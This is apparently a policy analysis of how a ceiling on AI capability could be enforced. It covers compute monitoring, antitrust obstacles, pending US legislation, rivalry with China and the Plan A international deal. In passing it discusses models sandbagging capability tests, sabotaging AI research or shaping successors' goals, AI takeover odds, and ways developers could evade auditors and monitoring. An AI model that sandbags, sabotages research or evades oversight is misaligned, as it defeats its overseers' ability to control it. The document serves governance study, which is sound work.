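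But much of the work of training can be done through inference. For reinforcement learning, a company could generate a model's attempts at inference-only sites and send the best ones to a small training site. Scher and Thiergart warn that traffic limits wouldn't stop this, because the attempts are ordinary text. Under the AI Futures Project's pacing proposal, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and auditors would check. The same rules could help protect a ceiling, but they would be harder to enforce if a company's own collective did its research, because the collective would constantly produce useful training data during permitted work.

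An inference-only site could also run a forbidden model trained elsewhere. Network monitoring could help detect the weights arriving, since they would take up hundreds of gigabytes. But the operator has legitimate reasons to load new models, so inspectors would have to check which model arrived.

Limits on traffic also help keep instances separate by making it harder for them to exchange their internal numbers. In Llama 3.1, the internal numbers for one token take up about 15,000 times as much space as the token itself. If the links between pods were only fast enough for text, instances in different pods could not practically share these numbers, though instances within one pod still could.

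Checks on individual workloads come closest to what a ceiling limits, which is the ability of each AI instance. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that run only approved operations, such as inference with a particular model on a particular server. A regulator could test a model, record a digital fingerprint of its weights and program the chips to refuse any other model. The test result would then apply to the model that customers use, although every retrained version would need a new approval. The approval could also set each instance's budget for reasoning, memory and tools.

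Until such chips exist, auditors could do a weaker version of this check with logs like those Dean and Larsen propose, which record the model and number of tokens for each inference job. Auditors would still miss some ways around the budget. A program on a customer's computer could pass one instance's notes to the next, and the data centre would record two separate, permitted jobs. Some customers also have agreements that prevent the developer from keeping transcripts, so auditors could not read those customers' notes afterwards.

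Separating training sites from the rest would greatly reduce the amount of training a company could hide. If the company could train on only 50,000 of its million chips, and reliable barriers prevented training on the others, a 6% error at the training sites would hide about 9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is far too little for a run of 10^26, but after two years of sixfold annual progress in training efficiency, it would be enough for three runs that each produced an equally capable model. A regulator would have to keep reducing either the error or the number of training chips, and would need the power to impose each reduction on developers.

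## Making the ceiling binding inside one country

Developers could agree among themselves on a binding ceiling, or a government could impose one by law. An agreement might come sooner, since it needs no vote in Congress. In September 2026, some customers of the leading American developers sued them for moving towards a joint slowdown. The developers were discussing pacing, but a fixed limit on what each company may build would face a stronger form of the same legal objection.

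### What the companies asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that society might need the option to buy time and that the tools to slow the whole frontier did not yet exist. They did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, so people who could act on the request supported it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that developers should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

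On 12 September, Amodei proposed going further. In the second step of his plan, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Training and technical progress would continue in the meantime.

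His rivals answered the same day. According to the customers' complaint, as summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step, embedded evaluators. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

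Nobody in this exchange named a level that models must not exceed. Rivals can all endorse slower progress without agreeing on how slow it should be. A ceiling would require them to agree on one measure and one number, which would also make the agreement much easier to prove in court.

### Why a joint ceiling could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that decides alone to cap its models does not break this law, and neither do several developers that separately reach the same decision. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit based on parallel behaviour by competitors can go forward only if the plaintiffs also allege facts that make an agreement plausible.

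If there was an agreement, how the court judges it depends on what the companies agreed to do. Competitors who fix prices, limit output or divide up customers generally lose, whatever their reasons were. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". The plaintiffs first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiffs can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefits.

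A joint ceiling limits the quality of what companies sell. Customers who get a worse product for the same price are in much the same position as customers who pay more, so a court might condemn the ceiling automatically. But it might instead apply the rule of reason, because the ceiling doesn't limit how many instances a company may sell and so isn't an output limit in the ordinary sense.

Even under the rule of reason, the companies could not rely on their most natural defence, that competition makes AI dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

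Safety standards have a better legal position. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused to protect them from an antitrust claim, but it accepted that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and if the procedures keep interested companies from biasing the result. A ceiling set by independent experts would therefore be more likely to survive an antitrust challenge than one negotiated by four chief executives.

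A ceiling would still be an unusual standard because it would limit the quality that customers pay for. Most safety standards set a minimum that every product must reach, and companies compete above it. The companies would have to show that capability itself creates the danger and that tests, safeguards and access limits could not control that danger.

The US government has objected to joint technical restraint before. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls. They settled without admitting the charge. The alleged agreement made cars dirtier, whereas a ceiling is meant to make AI safer, and a court would probably take that difference seriously. But under either agreement, competitors commit not to get technically ahead of one another.

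Before the customers sued, WIRED reported that OpenAI had approached members of Congress about whether an industry-wide slowdown could violate antitrust law. Amodei had suggested that the government mediate between developers, or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. The waiver Amodei described would let companies discuss a ceiling, but they would need a much broader waiver to adopt one together.

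### The customers' lawsuit

Four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for northern California on 18 September 2026. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. Their only claim, under Section 1, is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want a court order against the agreement and triple damages.

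The plaintiffs build almost their whole case from public statements. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as a sign that the executives knew they were coordinating. The day after Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

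Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, because it shows contact between the companies as well as similar opinions. But developers can work together on security incidents or testing methods without agreeing on how fast their models should improve. The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses to show what the companies discussed.

They also have trouble showing harm. As Levine explains, they argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements as well as for today's model, so slower improvement at an unchanged price is an overcharge. They concede that a deal made in September could not yet have affected the products on sale. A ceiling would make harm easier to show, because customers could compare the capped models with stronger ones from companies outside the agreement.

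The damages could be large. Suppose a court decided that a joint ceiling had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less. Each customer could claim $24 for a year, which the law would triple to $72. With 10 million customers, the total would be $720 million a year. In the assurance game described earlier, each developer earned only 5 points more by capping alongside its rival than by exceeding the ceiling alone. If legal costs reduced the payoff from keeping the agreement by more than 5 points, neither developer would have a reason to keep it.

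Antitrust law also makes it harder for developers to reassure one another. In that game, a developer had to be more than 75% sure that its rival would cap. A direct promise from the rival would reassure it most, but would be strong evidence of an illegal agreement. Developers could reduce the risk by each adopting a ceiling independently and publishing an outside evaluator's results. But if one developer publicly offered to cap if every rival did the same, and the rivals accepted, that would look a lot like the exchange in the lawsuit.

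At the start of October, none of the four companies had answered the complaint. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. No judge had certified the class or ruled on any of the claims.

### The case against an exemption

Congress could remove the legal risk by exempting a ceiling agreement from antitrust law. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, ruled out an exemption for "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. His worry is reasonable, since executives who meet regularly to decide how good their products may be could easily move on to fixing prices or keeping newcomers out.

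In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the industry policing itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that holds every company back equally would tend to preserve the leader's position. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly called Amodei's later proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would suit themselves.

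This criticism fits a fixed ceiling less well than it fits pacing. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, it has to stop, while followers can keep improving until they catch up. The companies would then compete mainly on price and reliability, which would help customers but hurt the former leader. The leader could still benefit if the ceiling came with tests that small companies could not afford, or if the leader could stop spending on research just as a rival was about to overtake it.

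The other objection, made by the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, is that private agreements between profit-making companies should not control AI safety. A ceiling would delay or prevent some medical discoveries in return for a lower risk of catastrophe, and the companies have no special authority to make that choice for everyone else. Government supervision would partly answer this objection. The Defense Production Act, a federal law on industrial preparedness, already lets companies defend themselves against antitrust claims if they acted under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsored for national defence. Officials would then have to approve the terms and monitor the meetings, so they might as well consider imposing the ceiling themselves.

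A company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals, and rivals may lawfully ask Congress together for one. The *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to that. A statute would also bind a developer that refuses to join a private agreement.

### Pausing training

Shortly after the July statement, the AI Futures Project published four ways the US government could pace the country's AI developers. The group's main aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. It believes the government could already require some pacing with almost no preparation, though some of the group's proposals might need approval from Congress.

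The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Any computing power they couldn't sell would have to sit idle. Auditors would have little to interpret, because any frontier training run would be a breach.

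A company could prepare for a pause by generating large amounts of training data beforehand, then training on it as soon as the pause ended. Its engineers could also keep making existing models cheaper to run. Customers could then buy more attempts or longer reasoning for the same money, which can improve a model's results without further training.

A pause resembles a ceiling only while it lasts, and it holds each company at whatever level it has already reached. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under other rules.

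### Reserving computing power

Under one such rule, developers would have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities about as much as spending another 5% of computing power directly on them would.

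Developers would have to publish the safety research because auditors would struggle to distinguish it from capability research, and much real work serves both purposes. If a company used its safety share to make better models, it would fund all the work and its competitors could read the results. The government would start with a share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted it. Companies would publish all results and most of the code, and auditors would decide on exceptions case by case. If that produced useful safety work without advancing capabilities much, the share could rise to 25%. However, companies might keep their best production code out of research they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to the models they run.

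A developer could get around the 70% rule by paying another firm to pose as a customer, generate training data and send it back. The ban on buying AI-generated data is meant to prevent this. Auditors with access similar to an employee's would check that outside customers were genuine, though the group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

Even perfect compliance would not hold capability at a fixed level. Under a 5% cap, a company with a million chips could use 50,000 for capability research, and if it grew to three million chips, it could use 150,000. Better algorithms would also make each chip more productive. The government would have to keep lowering the share to hold progress at a constant speed, and lower it to zero to stop progress.

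The group does want the government to measure capability, perhaps with an index like Epoch AI's, and adjust the shares in response. A law that raised the outside-customer share to 100% as soon as a company's best model reached a stated score would be close to a per-instance ceiling, enforced through computing rules. It would also give companies a reason to make their models score badly on the index, so it would need the safeguards against sandbagging described earlier.

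According to the AI Futures Project, a constant share would also cause most of its delay at relatively low levels of capability, even though the extra time would be more valuable later, when systems are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. A ceiling, by contrast, causes no delay until models approach the limit, and then prevents them from advancing further.

### Restricting the models used for AI research

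Some proposals target the use of AI to build better AI. The introduction to an essay by the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, calls this the biggest question in the debate over pacing. The AI Futures Project offers the age rule described earlier as an alternative to the computing shares. The rule would keep models less than about nine months old out of AI research. Customers might then get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would reverse the usual order and give society an earlier warning of what was coming.

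The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research could accept the rule too, because if they are right, companies would give up little by following it.

To enforce the law, auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with some practice. But much of AI research is ordinary programming, so an employee could ask a new model to speed up some software without mentioning that it trains other models. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be sensible, but they would also give companies more labels under which to hide AI research. The law would also need to define when training finishes, because a rule based on a model's age would not limit much if a company could keep improving an old model after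 its nine months had passed.

The group also mentions a version that uses a fixed capability limit instead of an age. No model above the limit could ever do AI research, and the group says this would be feasible in a single country only if the limit were fairly high. This is the part of its proposals closest to a per-instance ceiling, because it permanently limits the capability of each instance but not the number of instances. But it covers only AI research, so a company could still sell a far more capable model to a bank or a drug company for other work.

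The rule also would not stop a large group of permitted instances from designing a model above the ceiling, since each instance would comply. A ban on research into capabilities above the ceiling would address this more directly, but auditors would again have to distinguish this research from work on cost or safety.

### Limiting risk instead of capability

The AI Futures Project's preferred system would limit risk directly. Several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the risk that a company's operations would cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a maximum.

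The group uses the example of the period between AI that fully automates coding and top-expert-dominating AI. It supposes that at full speed this period would last a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It suggests that regulation could reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. That works out to a risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

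A government that cared about the total risk would need to lower the monthly limit if the dangerous period got longer. At 1% a month each, three companies reach a combined chance of about 42% in 18 months. If they all slowed down and took three years, but still used their full monthly allowance, the combined chance would be 66%.

Under a risk limit, a developer could lower its estimated risk in ways that other rules don't reward, such as building less efficient models whose reasoning people can read, monitoring its agents more closely, or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. It might also run many expert-level instances instead of one stronger model. But it could build the stronger model if it persuaded the assessors that the model was safe, so a risk limit doesn't set a fixed capability level. In practice, the limit might still act as a ceiling for a while, at the level beyond which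 developers couldn't convince the assessors.

Companies would press assessors for lower risk estimates, which would be worth a great deal of money. Officials could also use the system to punish a company they disliked or help a friend. The AI Futures Project points out that corruption is easier to catch when the rule concerns computing shares, because a chip either ran a permitted job or did not, whereas nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A ceiling falls between these two kinds of rule, because a test score is more objective than an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but people still choose the tests and the margin.

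The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that moment range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start sooner, but agree on trying moderate versions immediately so that officials and auditors gain experience. The same reasoning applies to a ceiling, because a government that waited until models reached the limit would have to develop tests, hire inspectors and set penalties just when companies had the most to gain by going further.

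### What lawmakers have proposed and adopted

At the end of November, Amodei proposed that federal law include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic adopted only a 14-day wait for itself. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is at least three times as long as the proposed legal wait, but both delay the use of each new model without limiting how capable it can be.

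Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he thinks obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both views. Under these rules, a state could set a lower ceiling than Congress did, and a developer whose model stayed under the ceiling would still have a reason to make it safe.

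In early December, Congress was considering three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in their other controls.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the government could control |
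|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Risky training, and how soon a much stronger model may help with AI research |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release of advanced models, which would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Dangerous models, and how fast capabilities grow |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Nothing by force of law |
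| EU AI Act | In force | Access to the EU market |

None of these measures sets a limit on how capable models may be. The SAFE AI Act comes nearest to mandatory pacing, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, covers how companies manage risk but leaves them free to build the most capable models they can. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six of the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

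A regulator with the power to block dangerous models could create a ceiling without new legislation by announcing that it will treat every model above a certain score as dangerous. Developers would probably challenge that in court, since Congress would have authorised the regulator to judge danger rather than capability. Under the MONITOR Act, the decision would also come at release, so a company could keep a stronger model for its own researchers, which a per-instance ceiling is supposed to prevent.

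The European Union already has more power than the United States over models on its market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), a later article from The Next Web, reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts internal testing beyond the law's reach. If they are right, the Commission could keep a model above a ceiling off the European market but might not be able to stop a company from building it.

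Fines of that size would be too small to enforce a ceiling. In the first game between two developers, with an accident cost of 10 points, the expected penalty had to be above 20 points to deter developers from exceeding the ceiling, and a developer that exceeded it alone earned 80 points of profit. If profit is 30% of turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover comes to 8 points, so a developer would still gain by exceeding the ceiling even if regulators caught every violation. The power to remove the product from sale is a much stronger deterrent, because the developer would lose the profits it had broken the rule to get.

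### Whether foreign rivals would win

An American ceiling would not bind Chinese developers. The usual objection to one is that China would take the lead and gain the customers and military advantages that American companies had given up. Huamani reports that the Trump administration wants American developers to outpace Chinese ones and that most Republicans agree. Amodei supports pacing but considers a pause undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

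The AI Futures Project estimated in the summer of 2026 that the United States led China by about four to eight months. But it thought China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. If China took a year to close a gap of four to eight months, it would be advancing at between one-third and two-thirds of its present speed.

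A smaller lead would shorten that year. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If China moved at half speed without American help, it would close a three-month gap in six months. The true gap is probably larger, because American companies have stronger unreleased models. For cybersecurity, the gap reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) fits the earlier estimate.

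The AI Futures Project gives several reasons for acting alone anyway. China might follow, since its leaders also want AI to be safe. If China did not, the United States could use the time to reduce the danger and speed up again once China was about to overtake it. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China could obtain the same systems almost immediately. If developers slowed down while they improved their security, the United States might have a larger lead by the time it reached the most dangerous capabilities.

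That last argument depends on how quickly security improves. If security stays poor, slowing down uses up the lead and achieves little. The group accepts that early pacing could leave less room for a slowdown later, and that a single country can gain at most a year or so of extra time.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for that purpose. Restrictions on chip exports would let a ceiling last longer, although they would help less if better algorithms kept reducing the number of chips a strong model requires.

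These arguments suit a temporary slowdown better than a permanent ceiling. American developers could continue up to the limit, so the year would begin only when the leading model reached it. After that, Chinese developers would gradually close the gap. They would have no stronger American model to copy, but American law would not stop them from passing the limit. Customers in other countries could then buy the better Chinese model.

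The law could cover every model that anyone sells or runs in the United States, wherever its developer is based. Foreign companies would have to respect the ceiling to serve American customers, much as they must follow European rules to sell in Europe. The law would work well for products that people use through a website, but badly for downloadable weights, which a business could run on its own computers without telling anyone. The inspectors described earlier could look for such use in large data centres, but not in every office.

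Congress could include an exception that suspended the ceiling once a foreign model came close to it. American companies would then run less risk of falling behind, and more lawmakers might vote for the bill. But a company that expected a suspension within a year or two would have a reason to keep its research team together, store training data and plan the model it would start building on the first day of the suspension. This would create an overhang, meaning unused computing power or methods that allow a sudden jump when a limit ends, and developers could go past human level faster than if they had never stopped.

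## Agreeing a ceiling between countries and keeping it

If China accepted the same ceiling as the United States, American developers would have less reason to expect a suspension and prepare for it. But the agreement can create its own overhang, because a ceiling on each instance lets the number of chips keep growing, and whoever breaks the agreement can use those chips to train a stronger AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed attempt to plan for this, though its critics doubt it would work.

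### What the countries agree to in Plan A

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A as a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. Superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 on the AI Futures Project's timeline.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, and new training stops for about six months while they install monitoring equipment |
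| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared capability limit at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | Models reach the level of top human experts, and the limit stops rising |
| Until about 2040 | The limit holds while vast numbers of copies work on alignment |
| About 2040 | The limit lifts, if people trust the alignment of what comes next |

The deal starts with each country declaring where its AI chips are and letting the other inspect them, using checks like those described earlier. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips went only to approved sites.

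Research then becomes public. Companies publish their training methods and the activity logs of their training data centres, but keep customers' conversations private and model weights secret. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo argues that monthly audits would give a company a month to cheat, and that auditors might mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research. If the logs were public, rival companies and governments could spot a violation almost immediately, but a secret project could read them too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, estimates that such a project could use 38% of all progress under this rule, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy.

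Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no world regulator. Other countries that have large AI programmes or help make chips join later. Countries also use tradable permits for computing power to limit their economic growth to about one doubling a year, which is still far faster than economies normally grow. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and a dividend paid to every citizen replaces wages.

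Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that the rules would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments could start without it by sending people to check that the machines were switched off, but they would lose the income from those machines for perhaps 6 to 18 months.

### The authors' odds

In July, the authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate. He thought there was roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan.

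An agreement is much more likely to break down than to end in catastrophe. One author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year. A five-year ceiling would then have a 29% chance of failing, and a 30-year ceiling would have an 88% chance. These figures favour Plan A's temporary ceiling over a permanent one, but they assume a constant risk, which is a simplification. Habit and better monitoring might make an agreement safer over time, or growing temptation to break it might make it less safe.

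The other main danger is a covert project to train or run AI beyond the agreed limit. The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* puts the median estimate at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. In a comment under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team says the project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading developers had before the deal. The team's model gives it about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20%.

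A covert project with a thirtieth of a leading developer's computing power, or 1.5 million H100s, could easily repeat a large training run of 2026. At the speed that Meta's chips achieved when training Llama 3.1, it could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. Plan A predicts that such a project would still fall behind, because the plan's ceiling is much higher than today's models and, in its view, passing that ceiling would take far more computing. A ceiling at the level of a good professional would be easier for a covert project to pass.

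Kokotajlo argues that if a secret project with so few chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects, with vastly more, could do it in months. The present race would then be even more dangerous than people who fear small secret projects think. He also argues that the open projects could move just fast enough to stay ahead of a secret one. This works only while the ceiling is rising. Once it stops, they would have to rely on finding the secret project, or on defences built by their own enormous number of capped instances.

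### Davidson's calculation

Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that Plan A could make a later race much faster. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. The fire is a runaway research loop, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do the next round of research faster. Plan A prevents the loop by holding software roughly still from about 2030, but it lets computing power keep growing, which would make the loop run faster if it started later.

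Davidson takes his growth rates from the AI Futures Project. Computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, which makes 125-fold, or roughly a hundredfold, over the three years. It then grows fivefold for one more year and about 1.6-fold in each of the next six, which makes nearly another hundredfold by 2040. The group also estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes the loop about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor R, the loop is faster by

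5^(log₁₀ R)

A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so it makes the loop 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. A ten-thousandfold increase is four such steps and makes it 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600.

| When the deal breaks | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the loop | Time for a loop that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
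| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

Published but banned algorithms add to the danger. Under the deal, companies may keep studying new algorithms if they publish them, and regulators decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. Many more companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to try.

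A faster loop makes the agreement less stable and its failure worse. If one project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, its rivals might have no time to respond, so every project would be tempted to go first. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer that exceeded the ceiling alone got 5 points less than if both had capped. If an overhang raised the payoff from exceeding the ceiling alone by more than 5 points, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

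This applies to any per-instance ceiling that doesn't limit the number of instances, because more instances need more chips. The longer the ceiling holds, the more a country could gain by breaking it.

The 600-fold figure is probably too high. A reader's comment under the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps need time rather than computing. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips won't produce it sooner. If a tenth of the original year was spent on such waiting, the loop would take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040, so the chips added over those seven years would save less than two weeks. But 37 days might still be too short for rival governments to agree on a response.

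How much the speed matters also depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. Davidson acknowledges that if the loop was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented a runaway loop and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan could create a new danger. Kokotajlo answers that years of research would leave people better prepared even if the deal collapsed. That may well be true, but the benefit depends on how much they learn about alignment in the meantime, and the stock of chips will keep growing however much they learn.

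### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A proposes to deal with the overhang through mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the chips the other has installed since signing it. Both then return to roughly the computing power they had before the agreement, which they keep in protected reserves.

The scenario combines two ways to do this. New American chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Each country would also build its new data centres near the other's territory, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If China moved to seize the American sites, the operators would destroy the chips as they left. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that more distant sites would be worse, because one side might manage to defend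 its chips, or the other might decide attacking them was not worth the trouble. Kokotajlo says other countries could host the data centres, and that some governments might welcome them for the money and influence.

Davidson doubts that either side would detect a violation quickly enough. A delay of a few days might let the violator finish, or copy its new weights and methods elsewhere before the chips were destroyed. The violator could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring, so he wants AI systems everywhere to refuse to help with this.

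Even after detecting a violation, a government might not be able to destroy the chips in time. The violator could have disabled the shutdown codes in advance and flown in troops to defend the sites. A third power makes enforcement harder, because if Europe caught up and placed half its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

Davidson's greatest worry is that a government able to destroy the chips would choose not to. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would deter the country trying to enforce the agreement. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American chips, China would lose its own new chips as well and might end up further behind. In Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. The United States holds 80% of the protected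 reserves and China holds 8%, so China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth.

The plan makes chip factories and robots easy to destroy as well as data centres, because a violator that kept them could soon replace what it had lost. By then, factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically if they detected a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy with no person able to stop it.

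Kokotajlo replies that destruction is meant to have extremely severe consequences, so that nobody threatens it over a tariff. A country would use it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival taking over the world, and would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He accepts that governments might back down if a rival's safety case looked convincing, and might be wrong to do so, but he thinks the world would still have had several more years to study the problem than without a deal.

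This reply works better for a rival's obvious bid for world domination than for a breach of a ceiling. A model slightly above the limit might give its owner only a modest advantage, and no government would wreck its own economy to punish that. Each side could then exceed the limit a little at a time without provoking the response meant to deter it. The agreement would also need smaller penalties, such as switching off some of the violator's chips for a month.

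### Holding hardware still

Davidson would prefer, at least at first, to stop building chips and factories and raise capability slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, a country would then need years to build the chips for a very fast loop. He also argues that this approach is easier to reverse, because governments could build more chips if they found software progress too risky. If they built the chips first and then found their monitoring inadequate, they would find it very hard to give up chips they had already paid for.

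Davidson acknowledges a serious drawback. Developers with plentiful chips can use models that are less efficient but easier to understand, such as large ones that reason in readable text, whereas a shortage would make them rely sooner on smaller models that reason in internal numbers. Better software is also easier to steal than better hardware. He would reduce this risk by strengthening security and favouring methods that work only on very large systems.

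Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. He still leans towards the original, mainly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than more copies of a familiar kind. And if the safest design needed ten times as much computing power, a world that kept building chips could have enough within a year or two. *Additional research for Plan A* leaves open the option of limiting capability mainly by restricting computing power, partly because such a limit would be easier to enforce.

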